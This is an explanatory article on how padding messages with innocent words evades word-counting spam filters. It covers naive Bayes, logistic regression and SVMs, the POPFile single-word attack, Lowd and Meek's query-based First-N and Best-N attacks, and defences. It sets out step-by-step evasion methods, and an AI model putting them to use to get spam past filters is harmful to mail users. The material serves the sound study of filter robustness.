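# How added words fool simple text classifiers, and what protects them

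## How does a text classifier that counts words reach its verdict?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail; other classifiers identify the language of a post, the subject of a paper, or whether a film review is favourable. Programmers usually train a classifier to label new texts by using examples that people have already labelled, rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. Many of the simplest classifiers treat a text as a collection of separate words, give each word a fixed number of points for or against a class, and add up the points. A sender who knows or guesses the points can shift the total by adding a few well-chosen words, and spammers learned to do this once such filters became common.

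### From a bag of words to a sum

The classifier starts by representing a text as a bag of words, recording which words occur in it, or how often, and ignoring their order. "Claim your prize" and "your prize claim" have the same bag. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, note that in sentiment analysis and some other tasks, whether a word occurs seems to matter more than how often, so it often helps to count each word at most once per text.

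Naive Bayes, a method that *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* describes as very popular in both commercial and open-source spam filters, gets from the bag to a verdict by way of probabilities. Write *x* for the bag of a message. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the message is spam:

$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}\cdot\frac{P(x\mid\text{spam})}{P(x\mid\text{legit})}$$

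The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the ratio of spam to legitimate mail before considering the message's contents. The second compares how often each kind of mail produces exactly this bag, which nobody can measure directly. Even thirty words, each present or absent, allow more than a billion different bags, so most new messages have a bag that no training message had.

Naive Bayes gets round the problem with an assumption that is plainly false and often good enough: within each class, every word occurs independently of all the others. The probability of the bag is then a product with one factor per word, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. If only the words present in the message count, the sum is

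$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{\text{words } w \text{ in } x}\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{spam})}{P(w\mid\text{legit})}$$

Each term after the first depends on a single word. A naive Bayes filter is therefore just a set of feature weights and a threshold, as Lowd and Meek point out in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. A word's weight is its log ratio, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The prior odds are the same for every message, so they only shift the threshold. Like any classifier that adds up one weight per feature and compares the sum with a threshold, the filter is a linear classifier.

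A word that never occurred in the training spam would have a probability of zero there and a weight of minus infinity, so that word alone would determine the verdict on any message containing it. Designers avoid this by smoothing, which in its simplest form means adding one to every count before computing the probabilities. A word that occurred nowhere in the training data has no weight, and classifiers usually skip it.

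### A filter with five words

This example uses a toy filter with a five-word vocabulary. Spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and the threshold is 0. The filter uses natural logarithms and ignores vocabulary words that are absent from the message.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 0.20 | 0.01 | +3.00 |
| claim | 0.10 | 0.02 | +1.61 |
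| meeting | 0.01 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| attached | 0.02 | 0.08 | −1.39 |
| thanks | 0.05 | 0.20 | −1.39 |

"Prize" is twenty times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00. The message "claim prize" scores 1.61 + 3.00 = 4.61, which is the logarithm of 100, so the filter's odds are 100 to 1 for spam. "Thanks, meeting attached" scores −5.08, or 160 to 1 for legitimate mail. A message's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold, so "claim prize" has a margin of 4.61. A second "prize" in the same message would add nothing to the score, and neither would "your" or "today", which are not on the list.

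Real filters differ in the details. Lowd and Meek estimate the same kind of probability as in the table, the chance that a message contains the word at all. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook version uses the word's share of all the running text in a class, so each repetition counts. Some versions also count a word's absence as evidence, since a message without "prize" is slightly more likely to be legitimate. Including that evidence would raise the weight of "prize" from 3.00 to 3.21 and move the threshold to compensate, but the filter would still be a list of weights. In practice the list is longer. The filters Lowd and Meek trained had just under 290,000 features, mostly words from the subject line or body, plus some properties of the message headers.

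### Other ways to learn the weights

Naive Bayes computes each word's weight from two frequencies and ignores which words tend to occur together, so it double counts evidence. Suppose that "claim" and "prize" often occur together, and that 8% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail contain both. The correct odds for a message with both words are 16 to 1. The toy filter would still put them at 100 to 1, because it treats the second word as new evidence even though much of that evidence repeats the first.

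Logistic regression, which the spam papers of the 2000s call maximum entropy or maxent, also adds a constant to the weights of the features present to get the log odds of spam. Unlike naive Bayes, it is trained by adjusting all the weights together to make the labels of the training messages as probable as possible given their words. If two words usually appear together, training can lower both weights until their sum fits the data. Jurafsky and Martin call naive Bayes a generative classifier because it models how each class produces its text, and logistic regression a discriminative one because it models only what separates the classes. They add that discriminative classifiers are often more accurate and therefore more common.

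A third linear classifier, the linear support vector machine (SVM), does without probabilities altogether. Let *y* be +1 for a spam message and −1 for a legitimate one, let *w* be the list of weights, and let *b* be a constant that plays the part of the threshold. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2+C\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr)$$

as Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) set out in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. The second sum is the hinge loss. A training message that already scores at least 1 on the correct side contributes nothing to it, so the messages near the threshold or on the wrong side of it determine the weights. The first sum makes large weights expensive, and the constant *C* sets how much expense a better fit is worth. Once training is over, an SVM reaches its verdict exactly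 as the toy filter does.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter marks as spam, and a false negative is a spam message that gets through. Researchers usually report the two rates separately because overall accuracy can mislead. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million posts, of which 100 are about a certain company. A classifier that labels every post as unrelated to the company is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100.

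Raising the threshold blocks less legitimate mail but lets more spam through. If the five words of the toy filter occurred independently, a threshold of 0 would catch 28% of spam and wrongly block 2.7% of legitimate mail. Most spam would get through because it contains neither "prize" nor "claim". At a threshold of 2, "claim" alone would no longer be enough to block a message, so false positives would drop to 0.7% and the share of spam caught would drop to 19%. Email providers care a great deal about false positives. *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers* observes that a filter that loses or misdelivers legitimate mail may be unacceptable even if it does so rarely.

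A fair comparison therefore holds one error rate fixed. Lowd and Meek set the false positive rate of both their filters at 10% and counted the spam that got through in 10,000 Hotmail messages from May 2004. Logistic regression had 31% fewer false negatives than naive Bayes. They attribute part of the high false positive rate to the Hotmail volunteers who labelled the mail, who sometimes made mistakes or disagreed about what spam is, so the comparison between the two filters is more trustworthy than either filter's error rate.

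### Why people still use them

Spam filtering is no longer the only large application of word-based classifiers. Developers of language models now use them to pick out good training text from the web. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) chose fastText, a small classifier that they trained on single words and sequences of up to three words. By their estimate, it can process 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors, while a classifier built on a language model needs about 6,000 processor-hours on H100s, which are specialised AI chips. fastText therefore uses more processor-hours, 80,000 in total, but on much less powerful processors.

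The gap in speed is wider for single texts. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) trained a variant of naive Bayes on 10,000 labelled news items, using word pairs as well as words. They compared it with a language model of 27 billion parameters that got no labelled examples. Naive Bayes scored 89.1% at sorting news into four topics, and the language model scored 89.0%. Naive Bayes took 0.03 milliseconds per text, while the language model took about 13 seconds, including the time it spent generating its reasoning. A language model fine-tuned on the labels scored 93.3% and took 42 milliseconds per text.

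People also recommend simple classifiers for small datasets, but the same experiments support this less strongly. DistilBERT, a small neural model, overtook naive Bayes on two of three benchmarks once there were about 250 labelled examples, but never did on the third, a noisy set with twenty topics. A language model can also classify text without any labelled examples, which naive Bayes needs for training.

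The remaining attraction of these classifiers is that people can read their weights. In *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025), a study of disinformation about the life sciences, a linear SVM on word features reached an F1 score of 0.97 (F1 combines the share of disinformation found with the share of alarms that were correct). The model's weights showed that "we", "she" and "my" counted against the disinformative class. fastText has an intermediate layer, but both of its steps are linear, so one can still trace what each word contributes to the final score, as *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) does. An attacker who obtains the model can read the weights just as easily.

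### Describing an attacker

Claims about how well a filter withstands attack mean little without a description of the attacker. Demontis and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. A spammer usually just wants to get one particular message past a filter that now blocks it.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system's inner workings and can at most send queries, which are test messages whose verdicts come back. An example is someone who opens an account with an email provider and mails drafts to himself. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker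 knows which features the filter uses but not their weights. White-box attacks assume the attacker knows a great deal, and researchers run them anyway to find out how a filter performs in the worst case.

The limits on what an attacker can change also matter. A spammer free to change everything could send a polite note about a meeting, which would pass any filter but wouldn't advertise anything. The message therefore has to keep its point and stay readable. Demontis and colleagues limit the number of words that can differ from the original, and the attacker looks for the version with the lowest score within that limit. Some experiments allow only additions, and others let the attacker swap words for synonyms or altered spellings.

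All of this concerns evasion, in which the attacker changes a message so that a trained filter misjudges it. In poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the training data, for instance by sending messages that will end up among the examples, so that the filter learns wrong weights. The spam literature blurs this distinction. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) uses "Bayesian poisoning" both for slipping a message past a filter with innocent words and for corrupting what the filter learns. One message can do both if, for example, spam padded with "meeting" and "thanks" reaches the inbox, the recipient reports it and the filter retrains on it. Those words then begin to count towards spam, and real mail about meetings is more likely to be blocked.

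## Why do added words change the verdict?

Suppose a spammer wants to get "claim prize" past the toy filter and can add words but not remove any. The message scores 4.61, and the threshold is 0. He appends, one at a time, the three words on the filter's list that have negative weights.

| Message | Score | Odds of spam |
|---|---|---|
| claim prize | 4.61 | 100 to 1 |
| claim prize meeting | 2.30 | 10 to 1 |
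| claim prize meeting attached | 0.92 | 2.5 to 1 |
| claim prize meeting attached thanks | −0.47 | 0.625 to 1 |

The third word gets the message past the filter. "Claim" and "prize" still contribute 1.61 and 3.00, but the good words, those with negative weights, now outweigh them. The recipient may not see the added words. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) reports 23 real emails whose senders had inserted hidden words into suspicious phrases.

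The attack works because a linear classifier gives each word a single weight, regardless of the words around it. "Meeting" lowers the score by 2.30 in a note from a colleague and by the same amount next to "claim prize", where a human reader would mostly disregard it.

The weights may be accurate for ordinary mail, in which people mostly write "meeting" because there is a meeting. When a spammer picks the word for its weight, it is no longer evidence of a meeting. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, padded a short spam with common English words and got it past SpamBayes, an open-source filter. They remark that the filter did what its designers intended, which was to pass messages with many good features and few bad ones.

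### The fewest words needed

An attacker who knows the weights can find the fewest good words that will change the verdict. He ranks them by the size of their weights and adds them to the message, largest first, until their sum exceeds the message's margin. No other set of the same number of words lowers the score by more, so if these words fall short, every other set of that number does too. In the toy filter, the running sums are 2.30, 3.69 and 5.08. Only the last exceeds the margin of 4.61, so the attack needs at least three words.

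At a threshold of 2, the margin of "claim prize" shrinks to 2.61, and two added words are enough to change the verdict. Raising the threshold to protect legitimate mail therefore lets an attacker succeed with fewer words. Lowd and Meek briefly tried a false positive rate of 5% instead of 10% and found the resulting filters more vulnerable.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) points out that a linear score is lowest when every word with a negative weight is present and every word with a positive weight is absent. An attacker who can only add words can include all the negative-weight words but can't remove the positive-weight ones. That is enough to get a spam message past the filter unless its margin is at least as large as the combined size of all the negative weights, which is unlikely in a filter with many thousands of negative-weight words. It is then more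 useful to measure how many words he needs, so *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) counts the minimum number of words that must change in each spam.

The weight of the heaviest good word determines the minimum number of words an attacker must add. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights of their two filters so that the median blocked spam had a margin of 1. The most negative weight was then −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in logistic regression. Disguising the median spam therefore takes at least eight words against naive Bayes but could take as few as two against logistic regression, even though the latter was the more accurate filter. Real attacks need more words because many good words weigh less and the attacker has to find them first. If no word has a negative weight, as in the spam filter that *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes,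 there are no good words to add.

### Words that always occur together

Naive Bayes makes the attack even easier by treating words as independent. Suppose that "best" and "regards" always occur together, in 5% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail. The pair is four times as common in legitimate mail, so it should divide the odds of spam by 4. But Naive Bayes gives each word a weight of −1.39 and adds both, which divides the odds by 16. Adding "best regards" to "claim prize" therefore lowers the odds from 100 to 6.25 instead of 25. A stock phrase of five such words would divide the odds by 1,024 instead of 4.

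Rennie, Shih and colleagues give an example in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers*. If "Boston" and "San Francisco" are equally good evidence for their own cities, a text that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times should be classified under Boston. Naive Bayes chooses San Francisco because it counts "San" and "Francisco" separately, which gives San Francisco six pieces of evidence to Boston's five.

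Double counting also inflates the evidence against the spammer, as it did with "claim" and "prize", so he has a wider margin to overcome. But his sales pitch limits which bad words he can use, while he is free to choose good words that come in clusters.

Logistic regression can correct the double counting, but added words can still cancel out the others because it sums one weight per word. The independence assumption makes the attack easier, but the attack would work without it.

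### Filters that count every repeat

The toy filter ignores a second "thanks". POPFile, another open-source filter, counted every occurrence, so a sender could fool it by repeating one mildly good word. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) started with a real pharmacy spam that POPFile gave a spam probability of 0.999829. They picked "one" at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words. POPFile gave that word a spam probability of 0.464, barely on the legitimate side of neutral. Adding it 1,000 times lowered the message's spam probability to about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹.

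Far fewer copies would have changed the verdict. A probability of 0.464 corresponds to a weight of −0.143 per copy, and the original message had a margin of 8.67, so 61 copies would have been enough.

In the word databases of several long-time POPFile users, between 50% and 80% of the 100 most common English words that POPFile did not already ignore leaned towards legitimate mail. The paper infers that a word picked from such a list would get a message through between 50% and 80% of the time, but this was not tested by sending spam to those users and counting what arrived.

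The attack can also poison the filter, because reporting the message as spam adds 1,000 to the spam count of "one". Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spams padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", then reported them. POPFile then classified an ordinary email containing those words as spam.

Many copies of a word have so much effect because the model treats each copy as independent evidence, although a word that has occurred once in a text is much more likely to occur again. Rennie and colleagues compared real word counts with the model's predictions. The model gave an average word a probability of about 10⁻²¹ of occurring nine times in one document, while the real figure was between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. They replace a count *f* with log(1 + *f*). In base 2, this leaves a count of one unchanged and turns 1,000 into about 10. If the weight of the word "one" stayed the same, its 1,000 copies would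 lower the pharmacy spam's score by 1.4 instead of 143.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming suggest capping the count, ignoring more common words, or ignoring words with a probability close to 0.5. SpamBayes counts each word once per message. Its developers chose this because it was more accurate in their tests, according to Peters (2004) in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes TextClassifiers*, a mailing-list reply about the paper by Rennie and colleagues.

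### Filters that use only the most telling words

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a filter that scores a message on only the fifteen words whose spam probabilities are furthest from 0.5. Adding neutral words doesn't affect such a filter. Graham's *Plan for Spam FAQ* gives the example of "onion", which can't displace "viagra" from the fifteen. The POPFile attack would also fail against this filter, because "one" is nearly neutral.

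Strongly good words, however, become more powerful when the filter selects words, because they can displace bad ones. Suppose that the toy filter used only the two words with the largest weights, whatever their sign. Adding "meeting" to "claim prize" would then push out "claim", and the score would fall from 4.61 to 0.69, a drop of 3.91 instead of 2.30. Adding "attached" and "thanks" would have no further effect, because they have smaller weights than "meeting" and "prize", and the message would stay just above the threshold.

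Graham's own mail contains examples of both effects of a heavily weighted good word. One spam got through his filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and "morris" (a friend's name), and only three of its fifteen most telling words pointed to spam. When someone mailed him his own article about spam, the filter gave it the lowest possible spam probability because innocent words had crowded out the many spam words in it.

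Graham argued that spammers could not exploit this, because the most innocent words differ between recipients. That defence depends on each user having a separate filter. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all their Hotmail users, so a word that worked on one account would have worked on the others.

### SpamBayes and the "unsure" verdict

SpamBayes uses up to 150 words per message and ignores those with a spam score between 0.4 and 0.6. It also combines the scores in a different way. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, give the rule, which Bogofilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin share. Let *f*(*w*) be the spam score of a word, from 0 to 1, let *n* be the number of words used, and let *F* be the cumulative chi-squared distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. The message score *I* is

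$$I=\frac{1+H-S}{2},\quad H=1-F\Bigl(-2\sum_w\ln f(w)\Bigr),\quad S=1-F\Bigl(-2\sum_w\ln(1-f(w))\Bigr)$$

*H* is the probability that *n* words with random scores would contain evidence of legitimacy at least as strong as the message's, so it is close to 0 when a message has many good words. *S* is the same probability for evidence of spam. By default, a message scoring above 0.9 is spam, one at 0.15 or below is legitimate, and anything between is "unsure".

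If a message contains strong evidence of both kinds, *H* and *S* are both close to 0 and *I* is close to 0.5. Robinson, who proposed the chi-squared method, gives an example in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*: someone forwards a spam to a friend while discussing spam. Ordinary naive Bayes often gives such messages a spam probability very close to 0 or 1, and Peters (2003) says in *How low can you go?* that this happens whether its guess is right or wrong.

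Under this rule, "claim prize" scores 0.97, which is spam. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 0.69, then "attached" lowers it to 0.57 and "thanks" to 0.46. One good word is enough to move the toy message from spam to unsure, and it is still unsure after all three.

The gap is wider in a longer message. If a message has 20 bad words with a spam score of 0.99 each, 21 good words with a score of 0.01 each outweigh them in a plain naive Bayes sum. SpamBayes moves to "unsure" after five good words but needs about 80 to reach "legitimate". *H* is close to 0 well before that point, so the later good words help mainly by making the message longer, until 20 bad words are no more than chance would produce in a text of that length.

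How much protection this gives depends on what the mail program does with unsure messages. Nelson and colleagues note that some programs put them in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox. With a program that leaves them in the inbox, adding five words would have been enough to get the spam there.

Wittel and Wu saw the same progression when they padded spam with common words. The filter rated most copies unsure with 50 added words and legitimate with 100. Their test probably overstates the attack's effectiveness, because the emails contained very little header information. Graham-Cumming (2006) reports this criticism in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* and adds that most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers. With incriminating headers, the added words would have had more evidence of spam to outweigh.

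### Scores divided by message length

Long messages tend to get extreme scores because they have more weights to add. Some designers therefore divide the score by the number of words. *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers* shows that this turns the naive Bayes sum into an average of the words' log odds, so many weak clues can no longer add up to a confident verdict.

Averaging also lets neutral words, which are much easier to find than good words, lower a message's score. The two words "claim prize" total 4.61, an average of 2.30. Adding three words with a weight of 0 leaves the total at 4.61 but spreads it over five words, so the average drops to 0.92. A filter with a threshold of 1 would now let the message through, although nothing in it counts as evidence of legitimate mail.

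Neutral padding can shrink an average but not change its sign, so it works only if the threshold is above 0. A filter that must keep false positives rare is likely to have such a threshold.

*Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers* also proposes a weighted average, in which a word counts for more the rarer it is and the larger its own weight, whether positive or negative. This was meant to improve accuracy, but it would also make padding with neutral words useless, because a word with a weight of 0 would drop out of the average. Adding good words would still lower the score.

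## How does an attacker find the right words, and how many are needed?

The spammer in the toy example could read the weights off a table. Real spammers can rarely do that, so they either guess which words are good or send test messages and see which ones arrive. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote POPFile, tried both against his own filter and presented the results at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. He called guessing a passive attack and testing an active one.

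Graham-Cumming later reported that when he tried the passive attack, adding random words to a short spam, only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. The active attack worked. According to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters*, he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding random words to each copy, and used the copies that got through to train an "evil" filter that helped him pick better words. He considered this impractical. Wittel and Wu agree that it would be too much work against a single user, but they think it might be useful against a large group who share one filter.

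The method also needs some early luck, because an attacker learns very little if every copy is blocked. Lowd and Meek found a way around this and estimated how many words an attacker needs with and without test messages.

Lowd and Meek trained two Hotmail filters, naive Bayes and logistic regression, on 500,000 labelled messages and tested them on messages from other users. The false positive rate was 10% throughout. On their rescaled weights, the median blocked spam scores 1 above the filter's threshold, so adding words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. If the words on a list average −0.01, the attacker needs about 100 of them. Lowd and Meek calculated their word counts from average weights in this way.

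### Guessing

Adding random dictionary words, the simplest approach, on average makes a spam message look more like spam. Lowd and Meek averaged the weights of about 23,000 dictionary words in their two filters' vocabularies, and in both filters the average was slightly positive, meaning towards spam. Adding 132 random words would double the median blocked message's margin above the spam threshold in naive Bayes, and adding 555 would do the same in logistic regression. Lowd and Meek repeat Graham-Cumming's explanation that most email was spam by then and much of that spam already contained random words, so a random word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate mail.

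Random words sometimes work. When Wittel and Wu added 100 dictionary words to their short spam, SpamBayes rated 978 of 1,000 copies unsure, and with 400 words it rated 858 of them legitimate. They suggest that their result differs from Graham-Cumming's because the filters were trained on different mail or compute scores differently. Common English words had the same effect with only about a quarter as many.

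Lowd and Meek also tried common words. They assumed that a spammer can't easily get other people's legitimate mail, so they took lists of frequent words from four public collections of English: Reuters news articles from 1987, written and spoken British English, and posts from 1992 on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. This helped, but with most of the lists a spammer would have needed to add more than 1,000 words. A word that is common in all kinds of English is usually common in spam too, so its weight is close to zero.

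The spammer does have plenty of spam, however. For the frequency ratio attack, Lowd and Meek divided each word's frequency in a public collection of news articles or conversation by its frequency in a public archive of spam from April 2004, and kept the words with the highest ratios. Naive Bayes computes its weights in a very similar way, but uses legitimate mail in place of the news articles or conversation. An attacker who had the filter's training data and settings could work out its weights exactly.

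The table gives the estimated number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Source of the words | Frequent words, naive Bayes | Frequent words, logistic regression | Frequency ratio, naive Bayes | Frequency ratio, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
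| Usenet | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Lowd and Meek summarise the frequency ratio results as 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against logistic regression, but these are the best results for each filter and come from different collections. The Reuters list that needs 112 words against naive Bayes needs 735 against logistic regression, while the Usenet list is the best against logistic regression and the worst against naive Bayes. A spammer who can't test his words can't tell which list to use. If he also doesn't know which filter he faces, spoken English is the safest choice, with 256 words in the worse case.

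Some later experiments assume that the attacker has more information. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* notes that researchers have used the most frequent words in legitimate mail as a stand-in for good words. These are easy to find with a labelled dataset, but harder for a spammer who has no access to his recipients' mail.

### Testing words on the filter

An attacker who mails himself drafts learns only whether the filter blocks each one, and most single words are too weak to change the result for an ordinary spam message. Lowd and Meek solve this by first building a message that the filter only just blocks.

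The attacker starts with one legitimate message that gets through and one spam that doesn't. One word at a time, he removes words from the legitimate message that aren't in the spam and then adds words from the spam, sending a query after each change until the verdict flips. The last two versions differ by a single word, and their scores are on opposite sides of the threshold, so the blocked version's score is no further from the threshold than the weight of that word.

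Against the toy filter, the attacker might start with the legitimate message "thanks, meeting attached" and the spam message "claim prize". He removes all three words of the legitimate message, and the empty message still gets through because its score of 0 doesn't exceed the threshold. He then adds "claim", which raises the score to 1.61, and the filter blocks the message. "Claim" is therefore his barely blocked message.

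He now adds candidate words to the blocked message, one per query. "Meeting" lowers the score to −0.69 and the message gets through, so "meeting" must be a good word. "Attached" and "thanks" would each lower the score only to 0.22, so he would miss both. If he had added "prize" before "claim", the blocked message would have scored 3.00 and he would have found no good words. Lowd and Meek acknowledge this can happen but say it is rare when a filter has many features. If it does happen, the attacker can start again with a different pair of messages.

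This attack is called First-N because the attacker stops once he has found as many words as he wants. It found 100 good words in under 1,000 queries over 60% of the time.

Best-N is a slower attack that looks for the strongest good words. The attacker also collects bad words by adding candidates to the version that barely got through and noting which ones get it blocked. He then adds one of these bad words to the barely blocked message and tries each good word in turn to see which are strong enough to get the message through despite the bad word.

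Suppose the attacker wants the 100 best words and has found 2,000 good ones. If 300 of them can overcome a given bad word, he discards the other 1,700. If only 40 can, he keeps those and looks for the other 60 among the rest. He repeats this with other bad words until he has his 100. If ten bad words in a row fail to narrow the list, he stops and fills the remaining places at random from the words still under consideration.

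Lowd and Meek ran both attacks 100 times against each filter, using the same 23,000 dictionary words as candidates.

| Attack | Words, naive Bayes | Queries, naive Bayes | Words, logistic regression | Queries, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency ratio, best collection | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

In an experiment on retraining, they also padded real messages with random words from a list of 1,000 until each message got through or had 100 extra words. With First-N lists, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam than before and logistic regression 99.8% less. With Best-N lists, the reductions were 87% and 99.9%.

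### Why the more accurate filter was easier to beat

Once the attacker could send queries, logistic regression took only about a third as many words to beat as naive Bayes, even though it was more accurate. The average good word has almost the same weight in both filters (−0.024 in naive Bayes and −0.023 in logistic regression), but the strongest good word in logistic regression weighs nearly five times as much as the strongest in naive Bayes.

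A spammer who guesses is unlikely to pick those few very strong words, but one who can test words will find some of them. This is why even the quick First-N attack on logistic regression needed fewer words than the thorough Best-N attack on naive Bayes.

Lowd and Meek then trained another logistic regression filter with a heavier penalty on large weights. Attacks on it needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expect an even heavier penalty to make the filter more robust but less accurate on ordinary mail.

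### What queries cost, and whether a filter can prevent them

Whether 60,000 queries are worth sending depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for a list that gets 10 million spams delivered. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 might be too many. The attacker can send queries in parallel to test many words at once. He could also combine the two approaches by running Best-N only on words with very high or very low frequency ratios, which would skip most of the weak words but might miss a few strong ones.

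An attacker learns far more from each query if the filter returns a score as well as a verdict. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, sent single words to a neural spam filter and recorded the spam probability it returned for each, so they needed only one query per word. The same method would expose a linear filter's weights. For example, a message to the toy filter containing only "meeting" has odds of 1 to 10, and the natural logarithm of those odds is the word's weight, −2.30. The attacker wouldn't need a barely blocked message or any counterweights.

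A filter that reveals only verdicts could occasionally give wrong ones to confuse the attacker. This would break First-N and Best-N as Lowd and Meek wrote them, but they doubt that it would help much in general. If the errors are random, the attacker can send each query several times and use the majority verdict. If the filter makes more errors near the threshold, the attacker may be able to infer from inconsistent verdicts that he is near it. The deliberate errors would also misclassify real users' mail.

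Detecting messages that contain a list of unrelated words seems more promising, but Lowd and Meek expected attackers to evade that too. A spammer could search the web for paragraphs with many of his good words, or use a language model to write sentences around them.

### How close to the minimum can an attacker get?

First-N and Best-N are practical methods without guarantees. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) study how much an attacker has to learn about a filter to get a given message past it with close to the fewest possible changes. They call this more theoretical problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

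The attacker has one message that gets through and one that doesn't, and can query the filter with any message he likes. He also has an ideal message, the one he would send if there were no filter. Let $x_i$ be 1 if word *i* is in a message and 0 if it isn't, let $x_i^0$ be the same for the ideal message, and let $c_i$ be the cost of changing word *i*. The cost of sending *x* instead is

$$\text{cost}(x)=\sum_i c_i\,|x_i-x_i^0|$$

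If every $c_i$ is 1, the cost is the number of words added or removed. The attacker's best option is the lowest-cost message that the filter lets through. A type of classifier is *k*-learnable in the ACRE sense if the attacker can always find a message that gets through at no more than *k* times that lowest cost, using a number of queries that is polynomial in the size of the problem. This limit on queries rules out trying every combination of words.

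The problem is easier when features can take any value, as a measurement can. The attacker finds two inputs on opposite sides of the threshold, as in First-N, then searches between them for the point where the verdict flips. From there he changes each feature in turn until the verdict flips again. A feature with a large weight needs only a small change, so he can work out the relative weights from the sizes of the changes. He can then change only the feature that moves the score most for its cost, and get as close to the minimum cost as he likes.

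Words are either present or absent, so an attacker can't change them gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that it can be very hard even to work out whether a particular word ever affects the verdict. Suppose a filter's threshold is a whole number, and so is the weight of every word except one, which has a weight of 0.5. That word can change the verdict only on a message that scores exactly the threshold without it. To find such a message, the attacker has to find a set of words whose weights add up to the threshold. This is the subset sum problem, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

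The attacker doesn't need to know about every word, though. Lowd and Meek give an algorithm that never uses more than twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes cost the same. It starts from a message that gets through and makes it more like the ideal message in two ways:

- It undoes any change that the message can do without.
- It replaces any two changes with a single different one, if the message still gets through.

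It stops when neither is possible.

Suppose the attacker's ideal message is "claim prize" and he starts from "thanks, meeting attached", which is five changes away, with two words removed and three added. He can put "claim" and "prize" back, and the message still gets past the toy filter with a score of −0.47. He can't then drop any of the three added words on its own. But if he removes "prize", he can drop both "thanks" and "attached". This leaves "claim meeting", which scores −0.69 and needs only two changes, removing "prize" and adding "meeting". No single change would have been enough.

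The algorithm can't get stuck with more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose the score has to fall by *D* and the best solution does this with *m* changes. At least one of those changes must lower the score by *D*/*m* or more. Now suppose the attacker is stuck with more than 2*m* changes. He can't undo any of them, so if he sets one aside, the rest lower the score by less than *D* in total. There are at least 2*m* left, enough to make *m* pairs, and at least one pair must lower the score by less than *D*/*m*. He could replace that pair with the strong change from the best solution, so he isn't stuck. The full proof also covers the case where he is already using some of the same changes as the best solution.

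The toy example also shows a weakness of the guarantee. "Claim meeting" gets past the filter but no longer mentions a prize. Lowd and Meek's cost formula can give a high weight to removing a product's name, but their factor-of-two guarantee for words holds only when all changes have equal weight.

They tested a faster version of the algorithm on filters trained on the same Hotmail data, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. It did better than the guarantee. With the full dictionary, the median number of changes was 23 against naive Bayes and 10 against logistic regression. The median run was within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and no run exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. These figures leave out 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the logistic regression runs, in which the attacker never found two messages that differed by one word and were classified differently.

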